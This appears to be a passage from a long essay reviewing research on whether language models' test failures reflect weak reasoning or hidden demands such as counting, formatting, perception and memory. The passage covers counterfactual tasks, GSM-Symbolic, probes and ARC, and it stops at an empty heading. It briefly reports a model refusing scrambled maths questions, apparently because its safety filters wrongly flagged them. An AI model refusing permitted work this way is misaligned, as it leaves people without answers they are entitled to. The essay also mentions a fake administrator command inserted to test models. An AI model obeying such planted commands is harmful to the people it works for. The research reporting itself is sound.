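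The gap was smaller for logic problems. GPT-4 got 98.8% right when the premises mostly agreed with common sense and 82.7% when the researchers rewrote them to contradict it. The unschooled adults who reasoned well about a distant planet had a similar difficulty with premises that contradicted their experience. But the researchers had often replaced only one word with another, such as "dogs" with "headphones". A model could change the word back and solve the original problem, so 82.7% may overstate how well GPT-4 reasons from premises that contradict common sense.

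The altered tasks may also have been inherently harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expected that people would also do worse at first and would manage with enough time. They concluded that models both reason and recite, in proportions that vary by task. This fits their results better than the claim that GPT-4 couldn't reason, because GPT-4 usually did much better than chance on the altered tasks.

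### Puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

Most people say that if *abc* changes to *abd*, *ijk* should change to *ijl*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 solved this and other kinds of analogy about as well as people did. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, then gave models letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and both pairs argued that the models' earlier success had depended on the puzzles' similarity to the training data.

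One shuffled alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t* and later contains *q a h v g m*. If *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, the last letter has moved forward two places in this alphabet, so *k w b f* should change to *k w b t*.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these puzzles require counting along a list, which language models do badly. If so, counting was an auxiliary demand, and the models' failures were weak evidence about whether they can reason by analogy. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote short programs that looked up the position of each letter. In the example, it found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, and it moved *f* forward by two as well.

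With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about the same success rate as people. Without code, it did significantly worse. Of its 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. For instance, in one type of puzzle, the intended rule was to put the letters in alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters explained the example equally well.

The result shows that GPT-4 could solve many of these puzzles, but it doesn't show that counting had been the obstacle. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code reasoned at length before answering. The reasoning alone could have improved its score. Millière and Rathkopf broadly accept the counting explanation but add that careful step-by-step prompts may also help models count. A fairer comparison would have let both versions reason and given code to only one.

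Looking up positions also turned the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers. A change from 15 to 17 is much easier to recognise than a change from *v* to *m*, so the code may have removed the unfamiliarity as well as the need to count.

In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell checked models' comprehension by asking which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet. The models were usually right. Many of the puzzles require a move of only one place, which a model that can name the next letter should manage, so the counting explanation is more convincing for moves of two places.

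Even there, counting may not always be a side issue. In one type of puzzle, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on. It got nine out of ten wrong because it defaulted to a step of one and didn't use its code to check. Webb and colleagues take this as more evidence of trouble with counting. But working out the step size is part of finding the rule, which is what an analogy test is meant to measure.

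### School problems with new names and numbers

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on school mathematics problems with changed names and numbers, which should barely affect a reliable model's accuracy. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of such problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times to make a test called GSM-Symbolic. A question about Ana buying 3 boxes of 12 pencils might become one about Omar buying 7 boxes of 15. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

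Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of those models. Because a model that finds one version of a problem hard will probably find the others hard too, they did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent tests. With this correction, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

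They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's team had said they did not. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. In phi-2, a small model among the eight, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic. For two others, the only explanation they could find was that the models had relied on patterns learned in training.

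This reanalysis weakens the original claim but doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to be statistically significant. All the models were also fairly small and are now old.

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 21 models, mostly newer but again fairly small, on the Apple problems. Nineteen did worse than on GSM8K, but only four of them by more than 4 percentage points. The best, Qwen3-14B, got 96% on GSM8K, 94% on the rewritten problems, and 89% on versions that needed two extra steps. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions, because the GSM8K scores cover the whole test, not just the 100 questions behind the templates.

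A drop of this kind doesn't show that a model can't reason. If a model has memorised some of the original answers, its score on the originals is too high, and its score on the rewritten problems is a better measure of its ability. A model that solves 94% of new school problems can evidently do most school mathematics, provided the problems really are new to it.

### Small models with known training data

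Researchers can be sure what is new to a model if they train it themselves. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on invented puzzles about short strings of letters. One operation moved every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so ABCD might become NOPQ. Another rearranged the letters, so NOPQ might become OPQN. The models learned to write out the steps for puzzles that combined operations.

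The researchers then changed the task (new combinations of operations), the length (longer or shorter strings) or the format (symbols added, removed or replaced in the prompt), one at a time. The models did almost perfectly on puzzles like those in training, but their accuracy fell steeply as the puzzles became less similar. They often wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new kind of puzzle restored their accuracy, which suggests that they had learned the particular kinds of puzzle in their training data rather than a general way to combine operations.

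This is stronger evidence about cause than any test of GPT-4, because the researchers knew exactly what each model had been trained on. But it is unclear how far this applies to large models. Zhao's models were trained only on a few kinds of letter puzzle. A large model's training data include many languages, subjects and ways of combining rules, so a problem that is new in one respect may resemble the training data in others. GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 rose from 60% to 97% after one worked example, without further training.

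Small models do sometimes generalise. The network trained on clock arithmetic, described earlier, eventually learned a method that worked on sums outside its training data. Experiments on small models therefore show that a model can write convincing steps without having a general method, but researchers have to test large models to find out how often those models do so.

### What newer models can do

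The figures for base 9 and shuffled alphabets are for GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024. Tests of later models have mostly altered tasks in other ways, and the strongest models now handle many of those alterations.

For their main test, Kirtane and colleagues rewrote 130 high-school competition problems, giving each a new story and different variable names but keeping the numbers and answer the same. GPT-5 got 97.7% of the originals and 96.9% of the rewritten versions right, a difference of one question. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very slightly better on the rewritten versions. Scores fell much more for some small models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters that dropped from 75% to 64%.

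In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, usually telling the model how to undo the change. In one version, the first line ran from left to right and the next from right to left. Averaged over all 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading models of early 2026. It fell by about half for some models with publicly available weights.

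Even the leading models struggled with some text layouts. On the 2024 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% right when the text ran back and forth along the lines, but 65% when it ran down one column and up the next. The lower score may not be a failure of mathematics, because language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, and scattering the letters makes a problem harder to decode. The models also had a length limit, and running out of space counted as a failure.

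To separate decoding from mathematics, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in a row and graded only the last. All the models with public weights did worse on that problem than when they got it alone. Long stretches of earlier work therefore seem to interfere with later reasoning even when the text is readable. This could explain some of the failures on scrambled problems, where decoding takes a lot of text.

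The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. We can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have solved the problem.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made more than 4,000 variations of the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh's team had found that a single irrelevant clause could cut a model's accuracy by up to 65%. In Golsefid's tests, irrelevant sentences made little difference to OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model trained to reason before answering. It scored 98% on the originals and about 97% with the added sentences, on a measure that weights bigger changes more heavily. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%.

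The models did worst on questions with an impossible premise, where the correct response was to point out the problem. O4-mini and two others did so only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise usually worked out a number. The weakest of the four models pointed out the problem 47% of the time. Luria wanted the opposite response. He expected villagers to reason from a premise whether or not they believed it, as these models did. Their arithmetic may have been faultless, but they didn't recognise that the question had no sensible answer. The instructions may have encouraged them to give a number by asking for one. However, the same models objected more than 90% of the time when a question left out essential information, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

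Adding conflicting instructions, such as a fake command from an administrator, also lowered every model's score. The drop may reflect which instructions a model follows more than how well it reasons.

The strongest models now do almost as well on reworded school and competition problems as on the originals, and only slightly worse on most scrambled text than on normal text. The gap remains large for many smaller models. None of these studies repeated the base-9 sums or the shuffled alphabets, so they can't show how much current models have improved on those tasks.

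### Why a gap might shrink

Newer models may have learned more general methods. GPT-5.4 could follow an explanation of an odd text layout, recover the problem and solve it. This is hard to do by matching the surface of the text to the training data.

But the AIME questions were public, and scrambling them didn't change the answers. A model that decoded the text could have recognised the problem and recalled its solution. The same is true of the reworded competition problems, half of which came from a widely used public test. These experiments are good evidence that models can cope with new wording and layout, but weaker evidence that they can solve new mathematics. GSM-Symbolic guards better against recalled solutions because changing the numbers usually changes the answer.

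The altered versions can end up in the training data too. GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, and a developer could easily generate many more problems of the same kind. Webb and colleagues had to consider this possibility because Hodel and West had published their letter puzzles before GPT-4's training cutoff. Webb's team tested GPT-4 with code on a new shuffled alphabet, and it did about as well as before. They also tested an earlier version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the puzzles were published. Without code, it did about as badly as the later version. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, though they can't rule out training on similar puzzles.

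Contamination is also hard to prove. One small model tested by Kirtane and colleagues solved 86% of the problems from the public test but only 31% of other competition problems with similar difficulty ratings. The model may have seen the public problems before, but the others may also have been harder for it, because more than half of them were about counting and probability, compared with 9% of the public ones.

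Sometimes the gap between a model's scores on original and altered tasks is small because the test is too easy or too hard. If a model gets nearly everything right, there is little room for a difference. One very small model scored 35% on the original competition problems and 38% on the rewritten ones, so it failed most of the problems in both sets. Longer problems can make a gap easier to see. When sums went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 60% to 24% in base 8, widening the gap from 38 to 59 percentage points.

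Training on altered tasks isn't necessarily cheating, any more than teaching a child to solve matrix puzzles is. A model trained on sums in base 9 might memorise the answers, learn to carry at nine, or learn to carry in any base. Its score in base 9 could be the same in each case. Testing it on longer sums would show whether it had memorised the answers, and testing it in a base missing from its training would show whether it had learned the general rule. Only the developer can search the training data to be sure which bases are missing.

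## Can a model know more than its answers show?

The scores for base-9 sums and scrambled problems came from what models wrote. A program picks each word using the model's probabilities, which users don't normally see. Researchers with access to these probabilities can compare how likely the model rates a right sentence and a wrong one, without asking it a question.

The sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" differ only in their third word. The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, multiplied by that of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. "Every child" therefore contributes the same factor to both. If a model then gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.1%, and gives "studied" 1% after either, the grammatical sentence is 40 times as probable as the other, and the model passes.

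The other method is to number the sentences 1 and 2 and ask which is better English. The model then also has to interpret the question and connect the better sentence to its number.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made the first systematic comparison of prompting a model and measuring its probabilities directly. They tested six models on grammar, predicting the last word of a sentence, and choosing a plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), and they worded the questions in three ways. With a few exceptions, models scored best when the researchers compared probabilities directly.

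Some linguists had already drawn strong conclusions about models just by asking them questions. One group asked GPT-3 to judge unusual sentences and inferred from its answers that it didn't understand even common words. Hu and Levy argue that this kind of failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. However, the six models they tested are now old, and none was given worked examples, which might have helped it answer the questions.

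Critics object that a probable sentence isn't the same as a grammatical one. A short, ungrammatical remark about the weather may well be more probable than a long, correct sentence about medieval tax law. In response, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives a formal argument that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. If two sentences have nearly the same message, a difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. This justifies comparing the probabilities of sentences that differ by one word, but not using a single sentence's probability to judge whether it is grammatical.

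### Smaller models lose more

Confusing instructions often hurt younger children's scores more than older children's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. For grammar and word prediction, they compared the probabilities the models assigned with the models' answers to direct questions. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared choosing between supplied answers with producing an answer. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people first think of $3.

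The more demanding method generally lowered scores, and it tended to lower them more in smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant on every task except the trick questions, though the Pythia models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training. On number puzzles and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier in training with the less demanding method.

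A gap between two tests is better evidence of hidden ability in grammar than in the number puzzles. Both grammar tests offered two alternatives, so a model with no knowledge of grammar would get about half the items right on either one. But a model that can't do number puzzles will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by luck and almost never write it by luck, so it would show a large gap without any hidden ability. On the trick questions, small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave much more to answers that were neither. A model that gives a higher probability to the correct $1.50 than to the tempting $3 hasn't solved the problem if it would write some other answer.

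### Finishing a story about a false belief

Some models can't take a test in question form. A base model, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, may continue a question instead of answering it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by ending stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate with an unfinished sentence. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to the two places that could complete it.

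They tested 17 models on 192 versions of the stories. In half of them, the main character is away when someone moves the object, and in the other half the character sees the move. The last sentence was either "John thinks the wine is in the..." or "John goes to get the wine from the...".

The researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of models, to make sure that the stories weren't in it. The table shows how often the base version of each model gave the object's original place the higher probability. A perfect score would be 100% when the character was away and 0% when the character saw the move.

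| Parameters | "Thinks", away | "Thinks", saw the move | "Goes to get", away | "Goes to get", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% on the standard false-belief stories with "thinks", above the 83% that people got in an earlier study. A researcher who used only these stories would miss that the model also chose the original place 81% of the time when the character had seen the object move. With "goes to get", its false-belief score was only 54%, but its answers depended much more on what the character had seen.

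Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" is responsible. People tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when they doubt it, and "Alex knows" when they don't, so a model may learn that what follows "thinks" is often untrue. People's answers to these stories show a similar effect. Even when researchers compare probabilities instead of asking the model a question, the result still depends on which unfinished sentence they use.

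### Lettered options and sentence endings

Researchers can also score multiple-choice tests in two ways. They can show the model lettered options and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D, or they can leave the options out of the prompt and compare how probable each one is as a continuation of the text. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with 22 models on eight public tests.

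In one of the tests, HellaSwag, the model has to choose a sensible ending to a short description. If a man puts bread in a toaster, for example, he is more likely to take out toast than to water the garden. The models averaged 70.8% when the researchers compared the endings and 34.4% when they compared the letters. Guessing would give about 25%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the models did better when the researchers compared letters (77.8%) than when they compared continuations (41.5%).

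Which method is fairer therefore depends on what is being tested. Matching an ending to a letter is an auxiliary demand if the test is whether a model can continue a story. But a question such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" is hard to answer without seeing the options. Giving the models up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but often didn't close them.

Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier to choose the format for each question. When its training labels were based on each model's own results, the classifier raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 5.7 percentage points over the better single format. However, its input included the position of the right answer, so it could have learned to pick whichever format favoured that position. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the models had more ability than either format showed.

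### When the answer has to be in JSON

Software developers often need a model's answer in a form that another program can read. A common one is JSON, which labels each piece of information and has strict rules for brackets and quotation marks. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Fan gave models 100 hard competition mathematics problems and asked for the working and the answer in a long JSON structure. To check whether the long instructions were the problem, Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

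| Model | Free working | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet and Haiku look equally good at mathematics in the first column, but their scores differ by 36 points in the last. On easy school problems, by contrast, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

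Fan argues that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has. A model has to keep track of brackets and fields in the same text where it does the mathematics. It can do both on a problem well within its ability, but near its limit the formatting takes capacity away from the reasoning. On problems that both models solved, Haiku typically wrote seven times as much text as Sonnet, which suggests that it had less spare capacity.

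Two further experiments suggest that JSON alone isn't the obstacle. A simple JSON structure with one field for reasoning lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's scores little or not at all. When the models reasoned freely first and then converted the result to JSON, Haiku scored 82% and GPT-4o-mini 57%. They could evidently do most of the mathematics they had failed to do inside the long structure.

A length limit explains much of Haiku's loss more simply, though. It cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers, and with a limit four times as high, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below its score with free working. GPT-4o-mini supports Fan's argument better, because the limit cut off none of its answers and raising it barely helped.

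It is also uncertain whether Sonnet can answer in JSON without losing accuracy. When Fan later repeated the test with the long structure, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's systems, since Sonnet's other scores held steady. That is possible, but the contrast between Sonnet and Haiku is central to the argument, and it depends on a result that didn't repeat. The study gives convincing evidence that a demanding format can hide an ability, but weaker evidence about which models are affected.

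### Reading a model's internal states

As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, called the model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. To build a probe for grammar, researchers collect the internal states for many sentences and label each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. The probe learns how much weight to give each number so that the weighted total separates the two kinds. If it also works on new sentences, the internal states must contain information that distinguishes them.

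*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the same kinds of sentence pairs using probes, probability comparisons and direct questions. On syntax, the models averaged 56% when asked which sentence was better, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes scored 97%, and the probability comparisons fell in between. The researchers conclude that probes come closest to measuring competence, and that even probabilities can underestimate it.

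But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a rule that the model never learned. He and colleagues guarded against this by also training probes on random numbers assigned to each sentence, and lowering the score if those probes did well. This would reveal a probe that had memorised sentences, but not one that had learned a grammatical rule from the model's record of the words in a sentence.

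In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden facts by asking three models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often different methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Probes did better than any method based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another.

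In 9% of the questions, the model didn't produce the right answer once in 1,000 tries, but the probe ranked it first after the researchers added it to the list. This may be similar to how a person can recognise a name they can't recall.

### A model that always answers yes

Researchers should check whether knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities before concluding that it is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, but the model always answered YES, so it scored 50%.

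Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, however, a probe would rank the valid one higher about 96% of the time, even for forms of argument that were not in the probe's training examples. But ranking the conclusions by the model's own probabilities for YES and NO would put the valid one higher 89% of the time, without any probe. The model favoured YES more strongly for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it always gave YES a higher probability than NO.

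Suppose a model's score for YES beats its score for NO by 9 points on valid conclusions and by 5 on invalid ones. Subtracting 7 points from every YES score would make all the answers right. Villuri and colleagues made a correction of this kind and raised the model's score from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had a similar effect, raising its score to 82%. A single fixed correction contains no information about which conclusions follow, so that information must have come from the model.

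Some of the probe's accuracy may have come from shallow cues such as shared words. Ranking the conclusions by how many words they shared with the premises would put the valid one higher about 76% of the time. But the probe was still right about 90% of the time when the valid and invalid conclusions contained almost exactly the same words, so shared words can't explain all of its accuracy.

In a larger model from the same family, the output probabilities were almost as informative as the probe. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output. They also found that when models write free-form answers, ten simple features of the text predict whether an answer is right at least as well as a probe does. A probe that detects wrong answers may therefore be detecting features of the text that wrong answers share.

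The method doesn't always find hidden knowledge. When the same researchers described an ant's long walk across a grid and asked the model whether it ended at a given point, both the probe and the probabilities performed close to chance, so the model apparently hadn't worked out the answer.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe may find information in a model that plays no part in what the model does. In some cases, a model contains relevant information, but something else determines its answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes models whose internal states contained both the right answer and the answer they later chose, and the two often differed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites a similar finding by Orgad and colleagues, who detected signs of an error inside models that were giving a wrong answer.

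To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can change that information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. The best-known example, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, is a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but probes could recover the position of every piece from its internal states. When researchers altered those states to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

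Kouwenhoven and colleagues did a similar experiment with one of the OLMo 2 models. They calculated the difference between its internal states for "thinks" and "goes to get", and added this difference to its states while it read stories with "goes to get". The model got better at the stories about false beliefs and worse at those in which the character had seen the move. The difference therefore seems to represent an association with the word "thinks" rather than an understanding of what the character believes. So even information that affects a model's answers may not reflect the ability the researchers were looking for.

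### Is any of this competence?

Hu and Levy propose treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction. Katzir argues that a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, but a model always performs the same calculation, so its failures show that it lacks the ability. This argument is harder to defend now that models often correct their mistakes by reasoning at length before they answer.

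The proposal is reasonable for grammar. A model that makes "has" 40 times as probable as "have" will nearly always write "has", so the comparison measures an ability that the model uses whenever it writes. The proposal is weaker for puzzles with supplied answers, because a model can give the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer and still never write it.

A probe result alone shows only that information is present in the model. The probe is a separate component that researchers train using the right answers. The result is better evidence of competence if a little help that contains none of the answers lets the model use the information itself. The model that always said YES meets this condition for most of its logic problems. A model that can't produce a fact in 1,000 tries doesn't meet it, at least until someone finds a way to make it produce the fact.

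Developers still have reason to look for such facts, because Gekhman and colleagues warn that hidden knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. Outside researchers often can't look for it in commercial models because the models' internal states are private. They can also lose access to word probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting outsiders look up the probability of any word they chose in one of its models.

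## Do failures on abstract puzzles show that a model cannot reason?

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that should be new to everyone who tries them. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to another grid. Like the matrix puzzles that psychologists give people, ARC puzzles require no school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, numbers and shapes.

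A model can fail an abstract puzzle because it reasons poorly, but also because it misreads the grid or makes a mistake when writing out the answer, and sometimes the test itself is flawed. Language models did very badly on puzzles that people found fairly easy, and many concluded that the models couldn't reason well. Song and colleagues, for example, trace failures at this kind of task to the way developers build and train language models.

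### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

In one simple puzzle, the first grid is a row of coloured squares, and the second is a single square in the colour of the middle one. People see a picture and colour in their answer on a screen. Models usually get text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, so a row might read 3, 5, 8 and the answer would be 5. The text format makes little difference for a short row, but in a grid 30 squares wide, a square and the one directly below it are 30 numbers apart, so a model has to piece together shapes that a person sees at once.

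Some models can take the picture instead, but they may not see it well. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on small puzzles in the style of ARC. It solved 8% of them from the pictures. When the researchers had it describe each picture in words first, it solved 20%. It described the pictures one at a time, so the descriptions couldn't give away a rule that appears only when you compare the pictures.

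Wang and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning on 50 puzzles and classified each failure by the first mistake. With pictures alone, GPT-4o misread 39 puzzles and made reasoning errors in five. With descriptions, it misread 24 and made reasoning errors in 13. It misread 15 fewer puzzles but solved only seven more, because reasoning errors often replaced the misreadings. The researchers conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. It was clearly a large one, but counting only the first mistake makes the model's reasoning look better than it was.

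Another way to separate the two is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with three models on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set that tests ideas such as "inside and outside". The models in this table could also write and run code.

| Model | Right answer from text | Right answer from image | Intended rule from image |
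|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People, who saw images, got 73% right. When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, and Gemini stated it four times as often. When a model stated the rule but produced the wrong grid, it had worked out the rule and then failed to apply it. The models often had difficulty judging the size of the grid. The answer format was a smaller problem, since most wrong answers were valid grids with the wrong contents.

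With text, the scores overstated how well the models reasoned. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people. For the row puzzle, Claude's rule was to take the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gives the right answer for 3, 5, 8, but it would also give 5 for 5, 3, 8, where the middle number is 3. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so a person looking at the picture would have no reason to think of this rule.

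But the people in the study never saw the numbers, and they might have taken similar shortcuts if they had. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. A rule like Claude's fits every example in the puzzle, so it isn't exactly an error.

More test grids would expose such a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them as text to models with publicly available weights. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the best models evidently had reliable rules for some puzzles. The other puzzles are harder to interpret, because a model that always knew the rule but got one grid in ten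 wrong on average would get all ten right only 35% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the stricter score whether a model had the wrong rule or applied the right one carelessly.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) varied the format separately for each stage of the task and found that images were better for finding the rule and text was better for applying it square by square. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained an image model only on ARC puzzles and reached 60.4% on the original test, close to the human average. But treating the puzzles as pictures is not enough to solve them. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a model of this kind on their own puzzles, it got only 18% of the test grids right, far below the best language model.

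### Where models and people stand now

Leading models have since overtaken most people on the original test, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Beger and colleagues cite a human average of 64% on a somewhat easier set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 scored 90.4%. The best commercial model listed by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scored 37.6% in December 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people have solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without training, though not necessarily that any one person solved them all. The models' rapid progress is evidence against the view that language models are inherently bad at these tasks.

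ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. At each step the player gets a 64 × 64 grid and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize first used the second-best person as the standard, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make that standard impossible to reach. ARC Prize now uses the median among people who finished the level. Those who gave up don't count, so an average person could score well below 100%.

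Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by two leading models and attributed their failures to three kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI later found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because the official testing program discarded the model's reasoning after every action, whereas a person would remember why they had made the last move.

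OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% overall when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%, a fivefold rise. But Zeng and colleagues give 7.8% as Sol's score on a hidden set of games and 13.3% as its score on the public set. The public score is probably the right comparison, because it fits OpenAI's claim that Sol's score tripled.

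The newest models also score much higher when they can keep their earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in results released on 4 December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in the same two setups. Most of these models' apparent failures therefore came from losing their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, also took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels when it could keep its reasoning.

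Memory is only part of the explanation. In about nine months, the best score in the standard setup rose from 0.51% to Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so models also got better at the games or at deciding what to write down. Some of the gain may come from practice with similar games. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and The Decoder reports that it improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

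It can also be hard to separate perception from reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well models do on ARC-AGI-3. When the screen was described only square by square, the score was 3 out of 28. Adding guesses about each object's role in the game raised it to 20, and adding the relations between objects raised it to 25. But recognising that one object is the player and another is the goal is a large part of working out an unfamiliar game, so the fuller descriptions may have left the model with less reasoning to do.

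### The Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

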